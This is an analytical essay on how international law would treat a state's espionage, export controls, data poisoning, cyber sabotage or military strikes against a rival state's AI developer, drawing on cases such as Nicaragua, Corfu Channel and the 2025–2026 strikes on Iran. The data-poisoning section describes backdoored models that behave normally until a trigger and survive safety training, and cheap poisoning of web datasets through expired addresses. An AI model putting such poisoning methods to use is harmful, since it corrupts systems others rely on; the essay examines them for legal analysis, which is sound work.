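The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the Articles on State Responsibility, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Articles 5, 8 and 11 set out the usual tests for when X is responsible for what A does. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as binding custom.

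Article 5 covers a company that exercises governmental authority under a state's law, such as a security firm that guards prisoners. It applies only to the governmental part of the company's work, so a state is responsible for arrests that a railway company makes under police powers but not for its ticket sales. If X licensed A to pursue dangerous AI projects abroad, much as letters of marque would license attacks on cybercriminals, A's hacking would probably count as X's act. A law that merely allowed companies to retaliate against hackers would not have this effect, because Article 5 does not cover permission for self-help.

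Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but the Court refused to treat everything they did as American conduct. It required proof that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the contras broke the law. By that standard, X does not become responsible for A's sabotage merely by buying A's models, paying for its data centres or owning its shares.

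X's instructions are enough to make it responsible for the acts it told A to carry out, without proof of wider control over A. The case is harder if X asks A only to copy B's logs, and A's engineers decide to corrupt the data while they are inside B's systems. X's responsibility would then depend on whether the damage was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If X's own intelligence officers had exceeded their orders in the same way, X would be responsible in either case. A government that wants to avoid blame therefore has a legal reason to use a company.

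Under Article 11, an act can also be attributed to a state that later acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, apparently without orders from the Iranian government. Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and decided that it should continue, and the Court held in 1980 that this had made the occupation an act of Iran. X would probably not adopt A's sabotage if its president merely congratulated A, but it would if the president announced that A would keep corrupting B's data until Y closed the project.

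### When a state must stop its own company

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by 11 votes to five in *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), although it never established who had laid the mines. According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, circumstantial evidence showed that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge. Albania should have warned the ships but did not.

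Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. X must take reasonable steps once it knows of a plan to harm Y, but it does not have to guarantee that no company on its territory ever does so. If X's intelligence agency learned that A was about to corrupt B's run, X could order A to stop or at least warn Y. If X kept quiet, it would be in much the same position as Albania. Y would have trouble proving what X knew, because the evidence would be in X. The Court allowed for this problem by letting the victim rely more freely on inference, though it would not presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory.

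Governments disagree about how far the duty applies to hacking. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN listed it among voluntary norms of behaviour, and Britain and the United States have since said they do not see enough state practice to make it binding in cyberspace. The duty also protects only the legal rights of other states, so if Y has no right against a remote intrusion that does little damage, X has no duty to prevent one.

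X might argue in turn that Y is knowingly letting B build something dangerous. States owe one another some care over hazards that cross borders. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that damaged farms in Washington State. But it required clear and convincing evidence of serious harm. The Albanian mines were already in the water, whereas B's system is unfinished and has harmed nobody. Y's duty would become much clearer if B's software were already breaking into foreign hospitals and Y knew.

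### What makes an intervention unlawful

If the act is X's own, Y can invoke the rule of non-intervention. In *Nicaragua* the Court held that a prohibited intervention must concern the other state's *domaine réservé*, the matters that a state may decide freely, and must use coercion. The Court's examples of such matters were a state's choice of political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. It found that American support for the contras met both conditions and was "a clear breach" of the rule.

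The Court has never ruled on an AI programme, but it has ruled on a similar question about armaments. The United States had complained that Nicaragua was building up its armed forces excessively and that this showed aggressive intent. The Court refused to consider the complaint. It held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted the limit, by treaty or otherwise, and that this is true of all states "without exception". By the same reasoning, Y can presumably decide for itself how capable a model its companies may train.

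A state's *domaine réservé* shrinks as the state accepts international obligations, but other states' fear does not create an obligation. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the present Court's predecessor, said in 1923 that the extent of this domain depends on how international relations develop. Some people will object that a superintelligence, unlike a tank, could escape and kill people in countries that had no say, so the decision to build one cannot belong to Y alone. Nuclear weapons can also kill people far from the country that owns them, and states have dealt with this mainly through treaties, which do not bind countries that never joined. Y has accepted no treaty that limits how capable AI systems can be.

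B is also a company. The rule protects Y's freedom to choose, so harm to one of its businesses is not automatically an intervention. If B had stolen A's model and X deleted the stolen copy, X could say its dispute was with a thief. That would be less convincing if Y had paid for B's data centre as part of a national plan. More states now have such plans. Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) cites a CNAS index that counted nearly 130 national initiatives, in more than 50 countries, to build AI free of foreign control.

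Lawyers also disagree about what coercion means. On the narrower reading, one state coerces another by pressing it to do something it would not otherwise do. On the broader reading, a state can also coerce another by depriving it of control over a matter, even without making a demand. Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, took the broader view in a 2022 speech. The difference is especially important for secret sabotage, because a government that blames its own engineers for a failed training run does not feel pressed to change its policy.

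### Reading B's logs

Spying rarely amounts to unlawful intervention. If X copied B's logs and did nothing else, Y would remain free to continue the project. If X later threatened to publish something embarrassing it had found, the threat would be the coercive act.

No general treaty forbids espionage in peacetime. States imprison foreign spies under their own law, but they seldom accuse the spies' government of breaking international law. Many lawyers infer that espionage in itself breaches no international rule. Others point out that states caught spying tend to deny it rather than claim a legal right to spy. The Court held in *Nicaragua* that violations do not abolish a customary rule when the violator denies or excuses them. Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, uses this principle to argue that Chinese and Russian hacking does not weaken the rule of sovereignty that both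 countries invoke. The same principle makes it harder to infer from decades of secret, deniable spying that international law permits it.

The method of spying can be unlawful even if the spying itself is not. The Court held in *Nicaragua* that American aircraft had breached Nicaragua's sovereignty by flying over it without permission. X therefore could not fly a plane over Y without permission to photograph B's data centre, but it could photograph it from a satellite, because no state has sovereignty over outer space. An agent who slipped into the building would also be on Y's territory without consent. A hacker could copy the same logs without leaving X, and whether that breaches Y's sovereignty is the most disputed question in this part of the law.

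X would probably say that it had to look inside B's network to check whether the report was true. Britain made a similar argument in the *Corfu Channel* case. Three weeks after the explosions, it sent minesweepers into Albanian waters, partly to secure the mines as evidence for an international court. They found 22, but the judges unanimously held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. They thought that a right to intervene to collect evidence would, "from the nature of things", belong to the most powerful states. Warships are much more intrusive than a hidden program that copies files, so the case does not settle whether X may read the logs. But the judges' worry applies well to a dominant developer's state, since few others could search foreign laboratories at will.

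How X used the logs would matter too. In September 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to give its companies a commercial advantage, and the G20 countries made a similar promise that November. Although these are political commitments, not treaties, X would find it harder to defend passing B's logs to A than keeping them to judge how dangerous B's system was. Austria has gone further. Its 2024 position paper, Kurosaki reports, treats industrial espionage by computer as a breach of sovereignty.

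Kurosaki thinks that AI makes the old tolerance of spying harder to defend. In 2015 hackers took the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and a former head of the CIA could still call it "honorable espionage work". Those records contained information about American officials, whereas a copy of a model's weights is the capability itself, and the thief can run it and strip out its safeguards. Kurosaki writes that a state that loses the weights "loses the capability", but the owner still has the model, so it would be more accurate to say that the state loses its monopoly. B's logs are closer to the background-check records, though they might contain enough about B's methods to help a rival copy them.

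### Withholding chips and models

States are much freer to stop trading than to break into computers. Nicaragua complained that the United States had ended economic aid, cut its quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and finally imposed a trade embargo. Its lawyers admitted that some of these steps were lawful individually, but argued that together they amounted to a systematic intervention. The Court rejected this argument in a single sentence, and added later in the judgment that a state need not continue a trade relationship longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other legal obligation requires it.

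The United States did have a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua, and the Court held that the embargo broke it. X should therefore worry more about its trade agreements with Y than about the rule of non-intervention.

American chip controls show how much a state can do within this freedom. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, cites an estimate that in 2026 China's Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as America's Nvidia. Anthropic thinks tighter controls, together with measures against distillation, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic is an interested party, but few people doubt that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Under *Nicaragua*, that harm alone does not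 make the controls an intervention.

The best argument on the other side starts from a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration that forbids states to use economic measures to coerce another state into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. The declaration is hard to dismiss as rhetoric because the Court relied on it in *Nicaragua* as evidence of customary law. Supporters can also argue that a state that controls something irreplaceable can put another under far more pressure than Washington could by refusing Nicaragua's sugar. Nicaragua could look for other customers, but a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

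Whether an embargo is coercive might also depend on its purpose. X could refuse to supply B because it did not want to help build a dangerous system, or it could offer to resume supplies if Y shut B down. The offer looks more coercive, because X would be using Y's dependence to influence a decision that belongs to Y. In its paper, Anthropic mixes the two purposes. It wants to keep computing power from a government it considers dangerous, but it also argues that a lead would help democracies obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states.

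*Nicaragua* is a serious obstacle to both arguments. The United States said openly that it wanted to change the Nicaraguan government's policy and behaviour, yet the Court did not find the economic measures coercive in the legal sense. It also did not consider how badly Nicaragua needed the trade. A later court could distinguish the case because the judges gave almost no reasons, but X would have the stronger argument today. In *AI Crossroads*, a commentary in the magazine *Beijing Review*, Wang (2026) accuses the United States of "technological hegemony" over its restrictions on foreign technology companies, but does not identify a rule of law that the restrictions break.

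Y has a more promising complaint under trade treaties. World Trade Organization (WTO) members have promised not to restrict exports to one another, with exceptions that include measures to protect essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. The United States maintains that each country judges its own security needs, but a WTO panel held in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia that panels may review such claims. A ruling might not resolve the dispute, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to function since December 2019.

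X may also annoy countries other than Y. The United States applies its controls to some chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. When President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, the European Community protested that he was breaking international law by regulating businesses outside the United States, and he withdrew the measures within months. If X ordered a chip maker in a third country to cut B off, that country could make a similar objection.

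### The restrictions of June 2026

The order against Anthropic extended the same kind of control from chips to finished models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived on 12 June and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it had seen the technique expose only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company complied but objected that the government had not followed a fair and transparent process.

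Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for anything that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip shipments to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one so broadly.

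The department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

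Foreign governments would struggle to call this an intervention. Washington asked nothing of them, and none of them had a right to an American company's model. Their citizens suddenly lost a service, which may have broken contracts or commitments on trade in services, but the governments could still make the same decisions as before. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicts that foreign governments will respond by building their own systems, perhaps from openly available Chinese models. If X cut off half the world to contain B, it might therefore prompt the creation of several more like B.

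X would lose much of this protection if it reached into equipment that B already had. X acts only at home when it refuses to sell B more chips, but a signal that switches off B's existing chips takes effect inside Y. A chip that stops working because X has not renewed its permission falls between these two cases. X could argue that it had merely declined to renew the permission, and that B had accepted this condition when it bought the chip. Y could reply that B can sign away its own rights by contract, but not Y's.

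### Corrupting the training data

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by corrupting Chinese developers' training data. The piece summarises their chapter in a 2024 book. They do not recommend such sabotage.

Corn and Jensen conclude that data poisoning would rarely be serious enough to count as a use of force. They also conclude that China's research is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack, so the United States could not plead self-defence, and that in most cases it is not an unlawful intervention, so countermeasures would usually be unavailable. Without either justification, the United States would need an operation that broke no rule of international law.

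They think that such operations exist. As with espionage, they find no rule that forbids cyber sabotage as such, so an operation's legality depends on whether it is coercive. It matters little that the data is corrupt, or whether it is public or private, though private ownership may affect whether the data falls within China's *domaine réservé*. The intended result matters most, and the operation may be unlawful if the United States wants to dictate China's actions or take away a decision that belongs to China. A carefully designed operation that did neither "would not otherwise be barred by international law".

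This gives X a possible defence. X could say that it had corrupted one experiment to gain a few weeks, and that Y remained free to pursue whatever AI policy it liked. This defence is stronger when the operation is more modest. But X wants to stop a system it considers catastrophic, and a delay of a few weeks would not achieve that. If X corrupted every run until B gave up, it would be deciding in Y's place whether Y could have this technology. Sabotage effective enough to justify the risk is therefore more likely to be coercive, at least on the broader reading of the term.

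The comparison with espionage is also weaker than Corn and Jensen suggest. States may tolerate spying because nearly all of them do it and it sometimes reassures them about their rivals. They have less reason to tolerate sabotage, which, unlike spying, changes what the target system does. Corn and Jensen cite several historical examples of peacetime sabotage, including faulty software that the United States is said to have supplied to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. But states carry out such operations secretly and rarely defend them as lawful, so the examples are weak evidence of what states believe the law to be. In *Nicaragua*, the Court upheld the non-intervention rule even though it found that breaches were "not infrequent".

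X also cannot be sure it will control the result. Kurosaki notes that a poisoned model may behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, and that the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. If B failed to notice the poisoning and released the model, people in other countries might use it in hospitals or power stations. X would then have made B's system more dangerous, and states outside the dispute could also complain.

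The most damaging objection is that *Attacking Big Data* tests sabotage against the ban on force and the rule of non-intervention, but not against a separate rule of sovereignty. If that rule exists, X may break it without coercing anybody. Corn has long doubted that such a rule exists, and in 2017 he and Robert Taylor, another American lawyer, argued that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules and does not itself prohibit anything in cyberspace.

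### Whether sovereignty is itself a rule

The British government agrees with Corn on this point. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said he could not derive from sovereignty a specific ban on cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. Britain has held this view since. Kurosaki connects it to the work of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, whose quiet intrusions into foreign networks might otherwise be unlawful. The United States has been less definite, saying in 2021 that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances" without committing itself to a separate rule.

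Most Western states accept that the rule on sovereignty exists but apply it only to intrusions with certain effects. Under the test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by independent experts hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, what matters is whether an operation caused physical damage or loss of functionality, or interfered with inherently governmental functions such as running elections. Kurosaki puts Japan among the states that take an effects-based approach. This approach suits Japan because its law now allows the authorities to enter foreign computers and neutralise attacks.

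The African Union's 2024 common position, issued on behalf of 55 states, goes much further. It holds that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computer infrastructure on another state's territory without authorisation, whatever the effects. Kurosaki lists France as a supporter of this view. African governments have been targets of hacking far more often than they have hacked others, so a strict rule protects them and restricts little of what they do.

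The Court's decisions support the view that sovereignty is a binding rule. In *Nicaragua* it treated the overflights as breaches of sovereignty in their own right, even though a reconnaissance plane damages nothing and coerces nobody. That finding would be hard to explain if sovereignty were only a background principle. Britain can reply that states agreed on the status of airspace in a 1944 treaty but have no such agreement about computer networks, where data constantly crosses borders without anybody's permission.

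Kurosaki believes that AI will push states towards the African position. Governments that want freedom to hack have kept the law permissive, but they increasingly own or host AI systems that they want the law to protect. Britain calls its AI computing infrastructure a set of "critical strategic assets". Twenty-four countries have promised to guard sensitive technologies against "undue access, influence, or control" by signing the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership. In January 2025 the United States put export controls on the weights of advanced models, though it rescinded them four months later. If an adversary copied such weights from an American data centre, the United States would struggle to say which rule of international law the adversary had broken.

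The leading developer has the most to lose if the law permits intrusions. X may want them permitted so that it can read B's logs, but A's weights are the most valuable thing a hacker in Y could steal. If X says publicly that mere access breaches no rule, Y can cite that position when its own hackers are found in A's network.

Kurosaki's argument about interests is stronger than his prediction about the law. He acknowledges that the number of states supporting a position does not by itself create a customary rule. The rule also needs consistent practice, and the states that do most of the hacking have not stopped. They may prefer to keep hacking and protect their own models with better security. A clear rule would mainly give a state a legal basis for countermeasures, and the state would still have to catch the intruder. Kurosaki argues that Washington cannot postpone the choice much longer,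 but not that it must adopt the African position.

### How the competing views apply to B

The three views give different answers for nearly everything that X might do inside B's network short of physical damage.

| X's act | African Union: any unauthorised access is a breach | *Tallinn Manual*: certain effects are necessary | Britain: only coercion or force counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading B's logs | Breach | No breach | No breach |
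| Copying B's weights | Breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| Making the training run fail | Breach | Breach if the loss of functionality is serious enough | Breach if it coerces Y |
| Planting a hidden flaw in the model | Breach | Uncertain until the flaw appears | Uncertain; Kurosaki thinks not |

Suppose X's intelligence agency enters B's network in March and alters some of the training data. B finds out in June, when the finished model makes strange mistakes. On the African Union's view, X broke the law in March, and would have done so even if B had caught the intruder before any data changed. Y would only need to prove that X entered without permission.

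On the effects-based view, Y has to identify the damage. B's computers and training software worked as designed throughout, so Y would argue that the model itself had lost its function. The argument would be fairly strong if B had to repeat three months of training, and weaker if B could return to a copy it had saved the week before the intrusion. The legality of X's act might then depend on how often B backed up its work. If B never discovered the flaw, Y could not identify any effect, even though X had achieved its aim.

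On the British view, the outcome depends on coercion. Kurosaki thinks that secret poisoning falls outside the British rule because it leaves Y free to choose its policies. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Braverman's speech. If coercion includes depriving a state of control over a matter it is entitled to decide, X might well coerce Y by secretly making sure that Y's national AI project fails. Britain could therefore condemn the worst sabotage without accepting a separate rule of sovereignty, but it would have little basis for condemning an operation that only delayed a private company.

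Kurosaki considers the African Union's view the best fit for data poisoning because it applies from the moment of intrusion, but this view also has a gap. He mentions researchers who showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60, without breaking into a developer's network. Large datasets often consist of lists of web addresses, and some of the addresses had expired, so anybody could buy them and change what a developer would download. If X corrupted B's data in this way, it would never enter a computer in Y without permission. A rule against unauthorised access would not cover the operation, and Y would have to rely on the operation's effects or show that X had coerced Y.

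## Force against an AI project and the exception for self-defence

If X fires missiles at B's data centre in Y, that is force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, even if B is a private company and nobody dies. This conclusion doesn't depend on arguments about coercion or the status of sovereignty. Unless Y has consented or the Security Council has authorised the strike, X can justify it only as self-defence.

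### When a cyber operation counts as force

A cyber operation can also be force. Most lawyers judge this by its scale and effects, asking whether the harm is comparable to what a conventional military operation would cause. If hackers open a dam and drown a village, they have used force, because a bomb with the same result would be force. The *Tallinn Manual* mainly considers how severe the harm is, but also how quickly and directly it follows and whether armed forces were involved.

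Stuxnet's legal status is disputed. The worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. It probably ruined about 1,000 centrifuges. Corn and Jensen note in their Lieber Institute piece that many people call this a use of force, but no state has. Some of the Tallinn experts thought it might even have been an armed attack.

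States' silence is hard to interpret. Iran may have wanted to play down the damage, and the United States and Israel, which most observers believe built the worm, never officially admitted it. But if effects are what matter, breaking 1,000 machines with software is much like breaking them with explosives.

An attack by X would come close to Stuxnet if it tampered with the cooling in B's data centre and burned out thousands of chips. If it only corrupted the training run, B might lose three months of work and a lot of money but no equipment. Most lawyers, like Corn and Jensen, would not call that force. But in 2019 France and the Netherlands both said that a cyber operation might count as force even without physical damage, and the Dutch gave very serious financial or economic harm as an example.

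Poisoning could also count as force because of its later effects. Suppose X knew that Y's navy would use B's model to aim missiles, and the corrupted model then caused a missile to sink a third country's ship. If X could foresee this, it could hardly argue that it had only altered data.

### What counts as an armed attack

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. For example, arming rebels in another country may break the ban on force without giving that country a right to respond with force. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful force. So if Y's hackers had burned out a few of A's chips, X might have a right to respond with force on the American view but not on the Court's.

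Most lawyers agree that some attacks are grave enough to justify self-defence, according to Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*. These include sending troops or militias across a border, bombardment with major effects, and cyber operations that kill people, seriously injure them or cause significant damage to property. Training a model is none of these, so X would have to argue that B's project was the beginning of an attack still to come.

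### How close the attack must be

In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later gave the classic statement of the self-defence exception when he wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lord Ashburton, who negotiated for Britain, accepted the standard and said Britain had met it. He pointed out that an American militia regiment had looked on while the rebels fired from American soil.

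Lawyers usually cite the *Caroline* case for anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an imminent attack, although in Ashburton's account the rebels were already shooting. Lawyers disagree about how much of Webster's formula still applies under the UN Charter.

On the restrictive reading, Article 51 of the UN Charter applies as written, and a state may use force only once an attack has begun. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, opposes any reinterpretation of the article. The International Court of Justice has never decided whether a state may act against an imminent attack. But in a 2005 case about Uganda's invasion of the Congo, it held that Article 51 does not allow states to use force to protect "perceived security interests" outside the article's strict limits. It said that a state with such concerns can go to the Security Council.

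The United States, Britain and many other Western states accept self-defence against an imminent attack. Middle East Eye describes a narrow version of the imminence test, which requires clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and a short time in which the defender must act.

A broader test of imminence uses the "last window of opportunity" rather than how soon the attack will come. Under this test, an attack can be imminent weeks in advance if the attacker is clearly committed to it and the victim will lose its chance of an effective defence by waiting. Michael Schmitt, the American law professor who led the Tallinn project, is the best-known advocate of this test, and most of the Tallinn experts supported it. Britain and the United States have adopted a related list of factors, including the probability and gravity of the attack and whether there will be another chance to stop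 it.

Preventive self-defence is the broadest form of self-defence, because it allows force against a threat that is not yet imminent. President George W. Bush's 2002 security strategy came close to claiming this right. However, when the United States invaded Iraq the following year, it based its legal case mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions.

X's position is weak under every version of the self-defence exception except the preventive one. B's system does not exist yet, and there is no evidence that Y has decided to attack anybody. The broader test concerns the last chance to stop an attack that someone has decided to make. X can fairly say that a strike will be harder once B has finished and copied the model, but this means only that X is losing its chance to stop B from having the system.

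In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard would relax the law where AI systems can predict threats years ahead. In their example, a system calculates in 2021 that a grave threat will appear in 2029 and that acting early will do less harm. They admit that the law does not generally permit such early action. In the running case, A would probably have the best forecasting system, so X would be relying on A's model to decide whether to bomb A's competitor.

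### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

States have already argued about whether one state may bomb another's facility because of what it might produce. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel said that Iraq wanted the reactor to make nuclear bombs, and that the strike had to come before Iraq fuelled the reactor because a later one could spread radioactive material over the city. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

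The United States joined the unanimous vote for the resolution. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, the United States held that nothing showed Iraq was planning an attack, and that having "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient reason for others to use force. That view would defeat X's case against B almost by itself. But Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told the Council that her government's judgment rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means, so the members may have voted for different reasons.

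Later practice is less clear. When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, few governments protested and the UN Security Council did not condemn it. Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018, so it offered no legal justification at the time for others to accept or reject.

Israel offered a justification after it attacked Iran's nuclear and missile facilities on 13 June 2025. Danon and Sa’ar (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, told the Security Council that Iran had secretly accelerated its work on nuclear weapons and that Israel had acted in "the last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring them. They also cited Iran's missile attacks in 2024, attacks by armed groups it supports and its calls for Israel's destruction. American intelligence agencies had concluded earlier that year that Iran had not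 decided to build a nuclear weapon and would need at least a year to fit one to a missile.

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), it claimed to be defending Israel and said it aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. The American claim therefore depended largely on whether Israel's attack was lawful. When the Security Council met, China, Russia, Pakistan, Algeria and others doubted or denied that the American strikes were lawful, and only Israel clearly supported them. According to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025), Iran cited Resolution 487 in its complaint to the UN.

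The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger war. The American *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) calls it the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict" and says that any judgment of how imminent the threat was must take account of decades of Iranian hostility. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, repeated the argument that the conflict was ongoing in a statement that the Jewish Virtual Library reproduced as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

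If that theory is right, X could avoid the question of imminence. It might say that Y had been hacking its companies for years, and that striking B was only the next step in an old conflict. Just Security points out several problems with the American version. President Trump had declared the 2025 war officially over. Also, the rules that determine whether an armed conflict exists are meant to give soldiers and civilians legal protection as soon as fighting starts, so the capture of a single soldier can be enough to establish one. An armed conflict can therefore exist without either side having a right to bomb the other, and Russia could not justify its 2022 invasion of Ukraine by saying that it had been fighting there since 2014.

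Most international lawyers who commented on the 2026 attack thought it unlawful. More than 100 of them signed a letter, reposted as CPNN's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*, that found no evidence of an imminent Iranian threat. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an advocacy group, defends the strikes as lawful pre-emption in its *Legal Position* (2026). Schmitt's position is more revealing than either because he favours the broader test. He was open to the argument that Israel's 2025 operation was lawful, but thought before the 2026 war began that no such justification remained.

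Many governments were much less critical of the attack on Iran than the lawyers were. Canada and Australia supported the United States within hours, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), while Britain, France and Germany said that they had not taken part and avoided the question of legality. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, report that Spain, Italy and later France criticised the attack on legal grounds, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the law but called it justified for global security.

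Shany and Cohen see two ideas in these reactions. One is that an act can be illegal but legitimate, as many people said of NATO's bombing during the Kosovo war. The other is a right of self-preservation, under which the law cannot require a state to wait for its own destruction. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* rejects the suggestion that the law must change to suit such views. At present the governments' statements do little to change it, because hardly any governments claimed that the strikes were lawful, and those that said an attack broke the rules, as a Belgian minister did, confirmed that the rules exist.

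Unfortunately, X could still conclude from this that if it attacked an unpopular government's AI project, it might break the law but face fairly minor political consequences.

### Necessity, proportionality and the duty to report

Even a state facing an imminent attack may use force only if nothing milder would work. This condition of self-defence is distinct from the plea of necessity, an excuse for breaking an obligation.

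In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the Court considered the United States' destruction of Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. It noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that attacking them had not been necessary. X should therefore at least tell Y what it believes about B and ask for an explanation. With three months to go, X would also have time to offer inspections, cut off B's supply of chips and bring the matter to the Security Council.

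Negotiations have to be genuine. The American letters of 2025 and 2026 both say that the United States had exhausted peaceful means. Just Security replies that Israel's attack interrupted the talks in 2025, and that Omani mediators expected technical discussions to continue the week after the 2026 attack began. More basically, it argues that failed negotiations over a weapons programme do not create a right of self-defence if nobody is about to attack.

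Force must also have a reasonable chance of removing the threat. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that after the June 2025 strikes, inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites and could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A strike on B might have a similar result. B's staff could restart from a saved copy of the weights at a site X did not know about, and Y would have no reason to let anyone inspect the site.

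Proportionality limits defensive force to what is needed to stop or prevent the attack, though the response does not have to match the attack exactly. In *Oil Platforms* the Court found that the United States responded disproportionately to the mining of one warship, which killed nobody, with an operation that destroyed two oil complexes and several Iranian vessels and aircraft. If X could stop a genuine attack by disabling B's network connection, it could not destroy the building. Bombing every large data centre in Y to be sure of hitting the right one would be even harder to justify.

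Finally, X must report its action to the Security Council immediately. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that the state using force must justify it. In practice, states have taken days to report. Israel reported its 2025 attack after four days, and the United States took five days in 2025 and ten in 2026. Reporting late does not make lawful self-defence unlawful, but in *Nicaragua* the Court treated the lack of a report as a sign that the United States had not believed it was defending anyone.

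The duty to report acts of self-defence is a serious problem for covert sabotage. If X secretly burned out B's chips and said nothing, it would have trouble claiming self-defence when Y found out. Reporting the operation would give up the secrecy that made sabotage attractive.

### Data centres as targets

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres show why lawyers keep the right to use force separate from the rules on choosing targets. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two of the centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Fire, power failures and firefighting damaged equipment, and people in the Emirates lost access to banking and delivery services. It is less certain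 that Iran aimed at the Bahraini centre. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a drone seems to have struck nearby.

Whether Iran could lawfully use force against the Emirates and Bahrain depends on Article 51 of the UN Charter. The United States and Israel were attacking Iran, but that does not by itself justify attacking other countries. Iran had a better argument for hitting American bases in the Emirates and Bahrain than for hitting a cloud company there.

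The law of armed conflict separately governs whether each building was a lawful target. Its rules bind the aggressor and the victim equally, and would apply to X and Y as soon as X fired its first missile. A state may attack an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Because these rules are separate from the ban on force, X could break the ban by bombing a lawful military target, or commit a war crime by knowingly bombing a civilian data centre even if it had a valid claim of self-defence.

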